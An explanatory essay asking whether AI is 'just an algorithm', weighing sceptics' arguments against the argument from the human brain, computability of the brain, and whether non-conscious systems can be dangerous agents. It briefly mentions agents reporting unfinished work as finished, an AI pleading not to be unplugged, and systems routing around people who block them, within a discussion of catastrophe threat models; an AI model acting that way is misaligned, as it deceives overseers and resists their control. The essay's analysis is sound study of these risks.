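# Is AI "just an algorithm"? What the comparison with the human brain implies for AI risk

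## What does it mean to say that AI is "just an algorithm"?

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe (the collapse of civilisation or the extinction of humanity) often say that it is "just an algorithm". They mean that an AI system is a computer program, and that computer programs do not do that sort of thing. Many of the people who fear a catastrophe agree that AI is an algorithm, but they reply that the human brain is a physical process too, and that it put one species of ape in control of the planet.

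An algorithm is a definite procedure for processing information. Long division is an example, and a child who follows its steps gets the right answer even without understanding why they work. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined the idea precisely using an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine could run any program that an ordinary computer can.

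The substrate of a process is the physical stuff it runs on. Long division gives the same answer whether it is done with pencil and paper or in the silicon of a phone. Substrate independence is the claim that the same process, with the same abilities, can run on different physical stuff. Nobody disputes this for long division, but some people dispute it for thinking.

Four more terms describe what a system can do. Capability is what it can reliably do when given a task and the means to act, as a satnav can reliably find a route across a city. Agency is choosing and carrying out many steps towards a goal and adjusting when steps fail. A courier who finds the bridge closed, phones the customer and takes the ferry shows agency, while a satnav shows very little. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Physical access is any route by which a system's outputs change things in the world, such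 as a person who follows its advice, a bank that executes its payment order or a robot arm. Power is the ability to bring about large effects even when others resist. Capability does not always bring power, since a chess grandmaster is highly capable but has hardly any power from being a grandmaster.

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a collection of numbers, typically billions of them, and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. A program cuts the user's text into short pieces, turns the pieces into numbers, and combines these with the stored numbers through many multiplications and additions to compute a score for every piece of text that might come next. It picks a high-scoring piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. A training procedure, rather than a programmer,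 sets the stored numbers. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions fit a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on instructions and tasks.

A language model outputs only text. To make an AI agent, developers run the model in a loop with tools. When the model's text contains a request to open a web page or run a command, an ordinary program executes the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, so the system can act on the results of its earlier actions. Every part of this system is an algorithm, so the dispute is over the word "just".

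### The arguments as premises

Three different sceptical arguments go under the phrase. In the harmless-kind version, AI belongs to a kind of thing that cannot be a catastrophic danger:

1. Every AI system is an algorithm running on a computer, that is, software.
2. Software is not the kind of thing that can cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore no AI system can cause a catastrophe.

Readers of the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar claim in 2021, in comments he answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One of them, Chris Thomas, wrote that algorithms "quite literally lack the necessary components to become a general super intelligence". Thomas accepted that people can do great harm with algorithms, so his claim is about what software can do on its own.

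The human-parity version sets a ceiling at the level of a person:

1. An AI with human intelligence would work as a brain works.
2. Whatever works as a brain works can have no more power than a person.
3. No one person has the power to bring down humanity.
4. Therefore such an AI would not have that power either.

Few writers defend this version explicitly. The physicist David Deutsch defends a related view, arguing that human minds can already, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists another related view among the objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021): it makes no difference whether a human or an AI is behind a malevolent act, because the impact is the same.

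The no-body version turns on physical access:

1. To do great harm, a thing must act on the physical world.
2. Acting on the physical world takes a body.
3. Software has no body.
4. Therefore software cannot do great harm.

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, holds a more demanding form of this view. He argued in 2023 that as long as AI lacks a body that can sustain and reproduce itself, "the existential risk posed by AI is precisely zero", because AI depends on people to supply its electricity and repair its servers. If they stopped, he said, ChatGPT would last a few seconds. Yampolskiy answers the simpler form by listing ways for software to act at a distance, including hired help and digital currencies.

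Against all three stands the argument from the brain:

1. The human brain is a physical process.
2. That process gave humans control of the planet.
3. A physical process on another substrate could have the same abilities, and nothing known makes the human brain the upper limit.
4. Therefore a machine process could produce comparable or greater power.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the third premise as a question in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), asking how anyone could show that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms" would do better than a brain.

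Some sceptics believe that minds have something beyond physics, such as a soul, that machines lack. Fix, however, accuses people who worry about AI of being the mind-body dualists. He thinks they suppose that a powerful mind could exist apart from the body that maintains it, whereas he sees the mind as an extension of the body. Russell, whose argument is about arrangements of atoms, is not a dualist either. Both men can accept that minds are physical processes, yet they disagree completely about the danger, because that premise leaves open what a particular physical process can do and what it depends on. Whether the brain's process is also an algorithm in Turing's sense is a separate question. The argument from the brain would be simpler if it were, but it requires only that some machine, of any design, can match what brains do.

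### Calculators and the word "merely"

The claim that AI is a harmless kind of thing most often appears as a comparison with calculators. Russell reports that unnamed AI researchers have told him superhuman AI is no cause for worry, because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world. Fix makes the comparison himself, calling current AI "souped-up calculators".

The argument fails logically because it generalizes from some members of a class to all of them, like arguing that bacteria are safe because the ones in yoghurt are. "Algorithm" is a very broad class that includes long division, the program that runs a washing machine and every computer virus. Fix himself acknowledges that calculators, combined with a knowledge of physics, let armies aim projectiles precisely, with results visible in the wars of the twentieth century. He concludes that the danger lies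 with the people who use the tool. That may be right about calculators, which have no agency, but it cannot settle whether a system with some agency is itself dangerous.

Alexander uses two examples to show how widely algorithms vary. One is a formula for parole decisions, which uses a little arithmetic to turn the heinousness of a crime and the age of the offender into a number. Asking it to play chess would make no sense. The other is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself a vast number of times. Its developers then applied the same learning algorithm to chess, where by his account it reached world-champion strength within a day, and later to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. He distinguishes this learning algorithm, which people wrote, from the game-playing algorithm it produced. He suspects that people who call algorithms stupid and narrow have something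 like the parole formula in mind. AlphaZero could not have learned to design rockets, but that was because it learned by playing games against itself, and rocket design is not such a game. The parole formula and AlphaZero are equally algorithms, so calling them that does not explain why AlphaZero can do so much more.

People make the same mistake when they say that modern AI is only statistics, mostly matrix multiplication (the bulk arithmetic inside a language model). Yampolskiy records this objection and replies that one could equally describe a crime as an interaction of neurotransmitters and ion channels. That description would be true, but it would not excuse the crime. The word "only" combines a correct claim about what AI consists of with a claim about what AI can do, which does not follow from the first. A brain can plan even though no single neuron can, so the fact that no single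 multiplication can plan does not show that an AI system can't.

Algorithms do have limits, since mathematicians have proved that no Turing machine can solve certain problems. But a sceptic who relied on those limits would have to show that causing catastrophic harm requires solving one of these problems, and the calculator comparison does not show this. Alexander borrows a remark from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. A submarine can launch its missiles whether or not what it does counts as swimming.

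### What experience of software shows

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the objections of three well-known sceptics of AI risk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the writer Michael Shermer and the economist Noah Smith, as the view that today's AI systems are "merely computer programs". Their own words are more careful than that. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), Aaronson wrote that the story leading from the next training run to the death of everyone had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill, but he declined to dismiss the possibility that advanced AI might one day need the safeguards given to nuclear weapons. Days later, in *Quips are what I've got*, he added that if language models really are "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text without understanding, there would seem to be little danger of their forming plans to take over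 the world. That argument ties safety to a lack of capability, so it would no longer hold if models gained the capability. Shermer, as Yampolskiy quotes him, objects that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies". Smith gave *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) the subtitle "It's just a chatbot, dude", but he exempted only chatbots and thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do whatever humans can do, might kill us all.

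These writers all argue from experience, which is a much better argument. The world has run software for about eighty years, in banks, hospitals and aircraft, and none of it has brought down civilisation. That is real evidence, so anyone who says the next program will be different should explain how.

The strength of the evidence depends on which record we use. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of an event in the coming year, after n years without it, at 1/(n + 2). Eighty years of software without the event give 1/82, or just over one per cent. If we count only AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and that record is three years long, the rule gives 1/5. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule assumes almost total ignorance at the outset. But the figures differ only because of the choice of record, and even the longer record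 does not show that the event cannot happen. Russell mocks the cruder argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so, "by induction", never will.

Smith's answer to the question of what is different was in effect a list of limitations for engineers to remove. The chatbots he described in 2023 ran only when a person prompted them, took in a narrow kind of input, and could not deal with a bank's systems unless engineers built them to. These limitations belonged to one generation of products, and engineers have since built agents that lack most of them. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (2026), Smith told the podcaster Liron Shapira that seeing what agents can do had raised his estimate of the chance of extinction or civilisational collapse to roughly ten per cent.

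The figure deserves little weight. Shapira got Smith to agree that it was a tenfold rise, but earlier in the same conversation Smith had said that he would probably have answered ten per cent a year before as well. He had also arrived at the number partly by pressing AI models until their estimates rose from one and a half per cent. His main fear is that a teenager will have a set of AI agents design a deadly virus and order it from a lab, and will then spread it himself in public places. He still thinks it unlikely that a superintelligence would choose to kill people. The reason for his shift matters more than its size. He had no objection to software as such, and he changed his mind when it acquired agency.

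Yampolskiy instead places the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who he writes must show that an AI system is safe, as with any other product. This does not really contradict the sceptics, since they are discussing what to believe and he is discussing what to permit. A drug company must run trials before it sells a pill, and nobody takes that as proof that the pill is poison. The burden on developers is a good reason to test AI systems before release, but it is no reason to think that a catastrophe is probable.

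### From possible to likely

The argument from the brain also has a gap, because it shows only what is possible. A working brain proves that some arrangement of matter can have human intelligence, so the premises support nothing stronger than the "could" in the argument's conclusion. They don't show that anyone will build a machine with that intelligence, when it might happen, or that the machine would be dangerous. Similarly, birds proved long before the Wright brothers that something heavier than air could fly, but not that anyone would build an aeroplane.

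The claim that a machine might have greater power than humans is weaker still, because no example of it exists. Two things support it. There is no known limit on such power, and Alexander's impression is that human brains are remarkably like rat brains, only much bigger, which suggests that scaling up a basic design can greatly increase its power. In the same post, he granted that people then learned from far fewer examples than machines did, and that reproducing human motivation and attention might take new ideas.

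To get from "could" to "probably will", the argument needs further premises. Someone has to build a system with enough capability and agency. Its goals, or its users' goals, have to conflict with human interests. It needs physical access, and the people who try to stop it have to fail. Shermer's complaint about contingencies has force here, because a story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, is only about 11 per cent likely overall. But that calculation covers a single story. Smith makes the opposite point to Shapira, that every additional way for things to go wrong adds to the total. Three independent stories of 11 per cent each would give about 29 per cent. Real stories are not independent, since nearly all of them begin with somebody building the same kind of system, so the total would probably be lower. We cannot infer any of these inputs from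 the fact that brains are physical.

We cannot assume that an intelligent machine will be hostile, either. Russell relies here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that gets better at driving does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The thesis counts equally against expecting a clever machine to become kind or cruel of its own accord. But harm does not always require hostility. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives the example of chimpanzees, which humans are destroying largely through habitat loss, despite laws that protect them. This is a reason to take indifference seriously as a source of danger, though it is again an example of what can happen and does not show how likely it is.

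Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he could complete the story that ends in everyone's death only in his imagination, and that he could just as easily imagine the next model saving the world from "various natural stupidities". He did not see why the first outcome should be a thousand times more likely than the second.

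## Is the human brain an algorithm?

Defenders of the argument from the brain often claim more than it requires. They call the brain a computer, or say that it runs an algorithm, and critics often attack those stronger statements. Four claims are in dispute, here listed from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The brain is a programmable computer, so someone or something could load different programs into it.
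2. The brain runs an algorithm, though perhaps a fixed one that nobody wrote.
3. A computer could simulate the brain, meaning that it could calculate what the brain would do closely enough to produce the same behaviour.
4. Some machine, working in any way at all, could match what the brain achieves.

Each claim roughly implies the one below it, but not the one above it. Weather forecasters simulate storms on computers without assuming that a storm runs an algorithm, and a crane can lift more than a weightlifter without simulating his muscles. A simulation must also run fast enough to match what the brain can do, since one that took a year to work out how to catch a ball would be too slow to catch it.

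### Is the brain programmable?

In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) called the standard objections to comparing the brain with a computer "pretty weak". One is that many parts of the brain work at once while a computer does one thing at a time, but computers have long done several things at once. Another is that brains are analogue, working with smoothly varying quantities, while computers are digital. Marcus replied that most early computers were analogue, and that nobody yet knows whether the brain is analogue, digital or a mixture. However, he used "computer" to mean any machine that processes information in a lawful and systematic way, and he conceded that the question is partly about definitions.

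The neuroscientist Romain Brette defines a computer more narrowly, as a machine that a user can instruct. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, he points out that a disorganised pile of transistors is not a computer, even though it could compute anything if somebody wired it suitably. He makes the same point about a founding result of his field, in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of simplified on-off neurons can carry out any logical function, given the right connection strengths. The modeller chooses those strengths in their model, but in a brain they change along with everything else, and no outside user sets them.

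Brette does not think that evolution programmed the brain, because the genome contains no map of the brain's connections and natural selection acts on random changes without a goal. Nor does he think that the brain programs itself by learning. Learning alters connections only in certain ways, so a cat cannot program itself to play chess. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he discusses the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who believed that the brain was literally a computer. Penfield was a dualist, so he could regard the mind as the programmer.

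One reply is that people can follow instructions for tasks they have never done, which looks a lot like being programmable. Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and eraser, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. But he was describing what a person can do with those tools, which does not show that neurons store and run programs. Brette seems to be right that the brain is not a computer in the everyday sense. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees, though he argues that the brain runs an algorithm.

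### Does the brain run an algorithm?

Byrnes compares the brain to a mechanical adder, a device that adds binary numbers with moving parts such as marbles. The adder runs the algorithm for binary addition, even though it makes no sense to ask which part of it is hardware and which is software. He thinks the brain also runs an algorithm, vastly more complicated and still unknown, which helps an animal find its way around, anticipate danger and control its muscles. One commenter objected that people who build adders start with a written procedure and then make a machine to carry it out, whereas nobody wrote a procedure for the brain. Byrnes answered that eyes form images the way lenses do, even though nobody wrote down the principles of optics before eyes evolved.

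To show that his claim has content, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. By his estimate, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the human central nervous system handle physical or chemical input and output. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas, and the rest include the neurons that drive muscles. He imagines removing the other 99.8 per cent and connecting what is left to an external computer through a futuristic radio link. If the computer were fast enough and ran the right program, Byrnes claims, the person would be as competent as before, and as likely to survive and have children.

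He says that nobody could make this claim about a spleen. If surgeons removed 99.8 per cent of a spleen's cells and put in radio links, no program could make up for the loss, because a spleen filters blood and a computer cannot. A computer also cannot produce stomach acid or carry oxygen. Turing made a similar distinction in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, saying that a digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope.

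A commenter replied that the brain does not look especially replaceable, since doctors already have artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps. But a dialysis machine has to clean real blood, so a general-purpose computer with a radio link could not do its job. Byrnes argues that the brain mostly turns some signals into others, which is all a general-purpose computer does. His figure of 0.2 per cent may be too low, because neurons in many parts of the brain respond to hormones, but his argument would still hold with a larger figure.

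The thought experiment explains the claim clearly but is not evidence for it. Nobody has done anything close to the experiment, and anyone who refers to "the right program" is assuming that such a program exists, which is what a doubter would question.

Other commenters complained that Byrnes had not defined "algorithm". One described a knotted wire that works itself loose because its surface repels itself, and asked whether the wire has computed how to untie the knot. The same commenter thought even the adder was an unclear case. In another exchange, Byrnes defined an algorithm as an information-processing task that a Turing machine could do. He answered "Something like that" when a commenter suggested that he was only applying Turing's thesis to brains.

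In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette insists on a stricter definition. A pasta recipe is an algorithm in a loose sense because it has separate steps, such as adding the pasta when the water boils, but the boiling itself is not algorithmic. He also rejects an inference he finds in his own field, that anything which calculates a computable function (one that some algorithm can calculate) must be running an algorithm. His counterexample is a box of gas with a heater and a pressure sensor. The pressure obeys the law P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, T the temperature, V the volume and R a constant, so the box turns each temperature into the correct pressure without any steps or instructions.

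Brette also contrasts a row of dominoes with a tent. The dominoes fall one after another, rather like the steps of an algorithm. When something pushes the tent, the whole structure moves at once. Physics can describe this movement exactly, but the description is not an algorithm. He thinks the brain, whose neurons interact in continuous time, is more like the tent.

The gas box refutes the inference. Whether Brette also refutes Byrnes depends on the definition of an algorithm. If an algorithm must have discrete steps, Byrnes has not shown that the brain runs one. But many computer scientists use the word more broadly. In *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), Copeland and Shagrir mention analogue, quantum, enzymatic and even slime-mould algorithms, and report that experts still disagree about what an algorithm is. The philosopher Corey Maley takes seriously the view that brains literally compute,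 but he gives a reason not to broaden the idea indefinitely. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), he writes that without empirical criteria for which physical systems compute, computation "remains a matter of perspective". Byrnes's comparison with the spleen is best read as an attempt at such a criterion.

For AI risk, whether the brain runs an algorithm matters less than whether a computer could simulate it. Engineers can simulate a tent on a computer whether or not the tent runs an algorithm. A simulated tent can't keep anyone dry, but the brain's main contribution to the body is signals, and a computer that worked out the right signals could send them.

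### Could a computer simulate the brain?

Byrnes supports his view that a computer could do the brain's information processing by pointing to the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. The thesis is about effective methods. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

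- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, provided that nobody makes a mistake.
- A person with only paper and pencil could in principle carry it out.
- It demands no insight or ingenuity from that person.

Long division meets all four conditions. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation for which there is an effective method. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by rote, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised version of such a clerk.

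Turing proved that a single machine of this kind, the universal Turing machine, can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. His proof does not cover every possible machine, let alone every physical object. He did not think anyone could prove the original thesis, and he said of a closely related one that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". One of the main reasons to believe the thesis is that several mathematicians defined effective calculation in very different ways and all arrived at the same set of functions. But they were all trying to define what a clerk can calculate, so their agreement is not evidence about what neurons can do.

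People often overestimate what the Church–Turing thesis shows about the brain. The philosopher John Searle wrote that, given Church's thesis, it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Jack Copeland uses the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for the related mistake of supposing that the thesis shows mental processes to be computations. Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, recounts in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* that he was astonished to find the fallacy in an encyclopedia entry he had written. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007), he explains that if neural activity is computation, and the functions that neurons compute are computable in the intuitive sense, then, by the thesis, a Turing machine can compute them too. The thesis does not show that these conditions hold.

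Byrnes needs a different principle, the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version in 1985. Copeland and Shagrir formulate it in *Physical Computability Theses* as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the thesis is true, a computer with enough memory and time could simulate one.

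But that is a claim about the laws of nature, and it could be false. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the equation for waves in three dimensions can turn computable starting conditions into behaviour that no Turing machine can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. Copeland and Shagrir wrote in 2019 that they knew of "not a shred of evidence" against even a stronger version of the physical thesis in the actual universe, but they regard all versions as open hypotheses. Byrnes points out that everything scientists have measured in neurons fits the known laws of physics. That is a good reason to doubt that the brain contains anything exotic, though it does not prove that a Turing machine can calculate everything those laws allow.

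The full physical thesis may not need to be true for a simulation to reproduce a brain's abilities. A digital computer cannot represent most continuous quantities exactly. But a brain keeps working through small changes in its temperature and chemistry, so its abilities can hardly depend on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage. A tiny error might lead the simulated brain to a different train of thought from the original, but a tiny disturbance could also change what the original brain thinks next.

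Randomness raises a similar problem. Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate an infinite, genuinely random sequence. If the brain uses real randomness, a computer could not calculate the particular sequence of random events in someone's head. But to behave like a brain, it would need only random events of the same general kind. Turing suggested providing them by connecting the machine to something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium.

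In his 1951 talk, Turing assumed that the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation. He listed this among several assumptions that people could reasonably challenge, and mentioned that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had challenged it on the basis of quantum mechanics. He also guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the first electronic computers, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

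The physicist Roger Penrose gave the best-known argument that the brain does something no computer can do. He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their insight cannot come from following those rules or any other such set. If physical processes in the brain produce that insight, some physical processes are not computable and the physical thesis is false.

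Copeland and Shagrir call Penrose's conjecture highly controversial. The best reply is that Gödel's result guarantees that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. If a mathematician's brain follows an enormous set of rules, she cannot inspect them all, and she cannot assume they are consistent, because mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. She may therefore be unable to see that the statement is true, and so unable to show that she is not following the rules.

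Even if Penrose is right, the consequences for AI risk are limited. Engineers might one day build a machine that exploits the same non-computable physics. And planning a cyberattack, for example, does not seem to require the kind of insight he had in mind.

### The body and its surroundings

Embodied accounts of cognition hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. A standard example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. He can get to the right place without calculating where the ball will land, by adjusting his running so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in his field of view. Part of the solution therefore depends on his legs and the layout of the field.

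Brette's objection to the computer comparison is partly of this kind. Computability theory deals with functions, which turn an input into an output. The brain is active even without input, its response to a stimulus depends on its state at the time, and its actions affect what it senses next. Brette accepts that functions can map the brain's present state to a later one, but he denies that they fully characterise the brain.

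Byrnes replies that algorithms can have inputs and outputs. The software that flies a drone keeps running when nothing unusual is happening, responds according to its current state, and continually deals with the effects of its own earlier commands. His thought experiment also leaves the person's eyes, muscles and legs in place, so she could still run for the ball. Embodied accounts are a stronger objection to the idea that the brain's program would think as before if it were taken out of the body and run in a sealed box. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini (2023) defend the view that thought is a kind of computation, but accept that an adequate theory must fit the situated and dynamical aspects of the mind.

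A system without a human body may still be unable to learn some of the things that people learn through theirs. This would limit how AI systems acquire abilities, and developers can look for the limit by testing what the systems can do.

### What each side needs

Even if Brette is entirely right, and the brain is not programmable and runs no algorithm, the brain is still a physical process that gave humans control of the planet. His case does not rule out a machine that could do as well. The argument from the brain depends only on the weakest of the four claims, that some machine could match what the brain achieves, so refuting the claim that the brain is a computer would not refute the argument.

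The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* The page describes intelligence as made up of algorithms and computations, but its argument does not rely on that. If some aspect of biological reasoning proved very hard to reproduce, according to the page, an AI could do the same kind of work in a different way. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and chose its moves very differently from how he did. Today's best chess programs run on a laptop and beat every human player, and they still examine millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster could do. Chess programs show that a machine can outperform an expert without copying how the expert thinks,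 but chess is a narrow game, so they do not prove that a machine could match every human ability this way.

People who apply the argument to today's AI need to show that digital computers in particular can match the brain in the abilities that matter for power, because "some machine" might turn out to be a tank of artificial neurons. A computer that could simulate a brain at a useful speed would be enough. Otherwise, they have to look at what AI systems can do, task by task, and that evidence does not depend on any theory of the brain.

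None of the four claims is enough to support the human-parity version, whose first premise is that an AI with human intelligence would work the way a brain does. Even proof that the brain runs an algorithm would not establish this, because different algorithms can do the same job. There are dozens of ways to sort a list, for example, and some are far faster than others. A defender of this version would have to show that the brain's method is the only way to achieve human intelligence, and then explain why the same method could not achieve more on faster hardware.

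The claim that software is a harmless kind of thing is hard to maintain if the brain runs an algorithm that a computer could also run, because software could then in principle do the planning that has gone into every war in history. People who defend this claim therefore have a reason to side with Brette or Penrose. But they would also have to identify something that brains have and software lacks, and show that nothing can cause a catastrophe without it. The most popular candidate is consciousness.

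## Can a system without consciousness or desires be a dangerous agent?

A creature is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, if there is something it is like to be that creature. Several skeptics of AI risk think that only a conscious being can have desires or intentions, and that a machine without desires or intentions can be dangerous only in the way that a bridge or a bomb can. On that view, even a computer that could plan as well as any general would never start a war unless a person told it to.

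### Searle and the Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in more symbols, and he uses the rule book to work out which symbols to hand back. He knows no Chinese, but as Searle tells it, the rules are so good that his answers look just like a native speaker's. In Scientific American ten years later, he explained that the rule book is the program and he is the computer. Since he can run the whole program without understanding Chinese, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if he does not.

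Searle did not think that minds were non-physical. He thought that the brain's particular causal powers produce intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something, and that a program lacks those powers. In 2014 he applied this to AI risk in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that people could program robots to kill everyone in sight. What he denied was that machines would do it on their own initiative:

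1. Computers will set out on their own to destroy humanity only if they have a real motive to do so.
2. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. Therefore computers will not set out on their own to destroy humanity.

The first premise fails. Searle agreed that a computer doesn't need consciousness to fly an aircraft, drive a car or win at chess, so a computer without consciousness could also crash an aircraft.

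In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion Searle drew from it. Searle had conceded that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain structures that function as desires do in a person. Häggström calls them z-desires, after philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If a person can come to want humanity gone, a program that duplicates her behaviour can come to z-want it, and would then act as she would.

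His everyday example is a chess program that scores each position it examines, using a formula with adjustable numbers. The program plays many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the numbers that tend to win. It may end up giving high scores to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, and it will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Even if the program doesn't really want its rooks on the c-file, its opponent still has to respond to them.

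This is a good answer to Searle, though it does not show that a machine is likely to form a z-desire to kill anyone. The chess program's aims are confined to the game. Häggström extends the example to a murderous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) by asking why it should be unable to do the same thing on a larger scale, but this shows only that Searle gave no reason why it couldn't.

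Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes a stronger statement from the review, that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle meant this literally. In an exchange of letters with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book he had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, he restated a distinction between features that things have regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mass, and features that they have only because people treat them in a certain way, such as the value of a banknote. On his view, a computer's intelligence is of the second kind. But a missile's explosion does not depend on anyone's description, even if the missile has a "target" only because engineers describe it that way.

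Other critics of machine consciousness emphasise the substrate. In *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Erik Bekkers and Anna Ciaunica (2026) call substrate independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis and argue that a conscious subject must have a living, metabolising body. They imagine an AI that begs people not to unplug it when the only socket is needed for a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI. However, they also call AI systems "powerful, non-sentient tools", and they assume in their example that an AI can plead as convincingly as a person. If somebody gave in to the plea, the baby would be in the same danger whether or not the AI felt anything.

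### Beliefs, plans and bus timetables

The AI researcher Walid Saba makes a similar case with less reliance on consciousness. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he reassures an imaginary aunt that language models cannot be dangerous, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. He accepts that people may come to harm by trusting what the models produce, but thinks that the models are harmless on their own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

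1. To pursue harm as a goal, a system needs a plan made up of smaller steps.
2. Before it moves on to the next step, it has to know that it has completed the present one.
3. To know that, it has to tell what is true now that was not true before.
4. Language models cannot tell what is true.
5. Therefore language models cannot pursue harm as a goal.

This is a better argument than Searle's, because its fourth premise is about what a system can do, which people can test. Saba supports the premise by pointing out that a language model takes in text without being able to decide which parts of it are true. That is a fair criticism of a model that can rely only on its stored numbers, and chatbots do state falsehoods with confidence. But a system can finish one step and start another without a general ability to tell truth from falsehood. A thermostat registers that the room has reached 20 degrees,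 and an agent repairing software can run the software's tests and work from the results. Saba calls the models "passive", and his fourth premise is plausible only while they are. Agents do misread results and report unfinished work as finished, which limits how long a plan they can carry out, but they can still carry out shorter ones.

The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, expects ordinary engineering risks from AI, including more efficient killer drones, and puts these in the same category as the risk that nuclear weapons will end the world. He rejects as nonsense a special fear of AI that differs in kind from the fear of a collapsing bridge. He thinks that words like "superintelligence" and "intention", as people with this fear use them, make sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI. An infant learns to separate itself from the world because there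 is a world for it to experience. Rao considers the contents of the internet a junk heap that is not about a world in the same way, so he concludes that a system trained on them has no self to which its supposed superintelligence could belong.

Rao is more open than Searle to the idea that silicon could support experience. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons with circuits that do the same job, and sees no good reason why the salamander's experience must disappear in the process. He also allows that AI systems with robot bodies might develop the right sort of experience. He thinks a special problem of aligning an AI's goals with people's might arise only then, and he considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

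He makes fun of people who measure intelligence by how many moves ahead a system thinks. By that measure, a printed bus timetable "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead" and is smarter than anyone who cannot memorise it. The joke is a fair objection to the measure, but a timetable also can't adapt when a road closes, while a dispatcher can send the bus another way. Finding another way is part of agency, and it distinguishes some AI systems from bridges, which don't respond to reinforcement by finding new ways to fail. A system that tries a different route whenever people block the first one requires different precautions, whether or not it is conscious.

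One of Rao's readers imagined robots that engineers had trained to understand what was going on, make plans, and change those plans when they failed. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such robots, that they would not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. If "want" means only what it means for the chess program, these questions apply equally to a machine that experiences nothing, and knowing whether the machine has experiences does not help to answer them.

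### Predicting a machine by its goals

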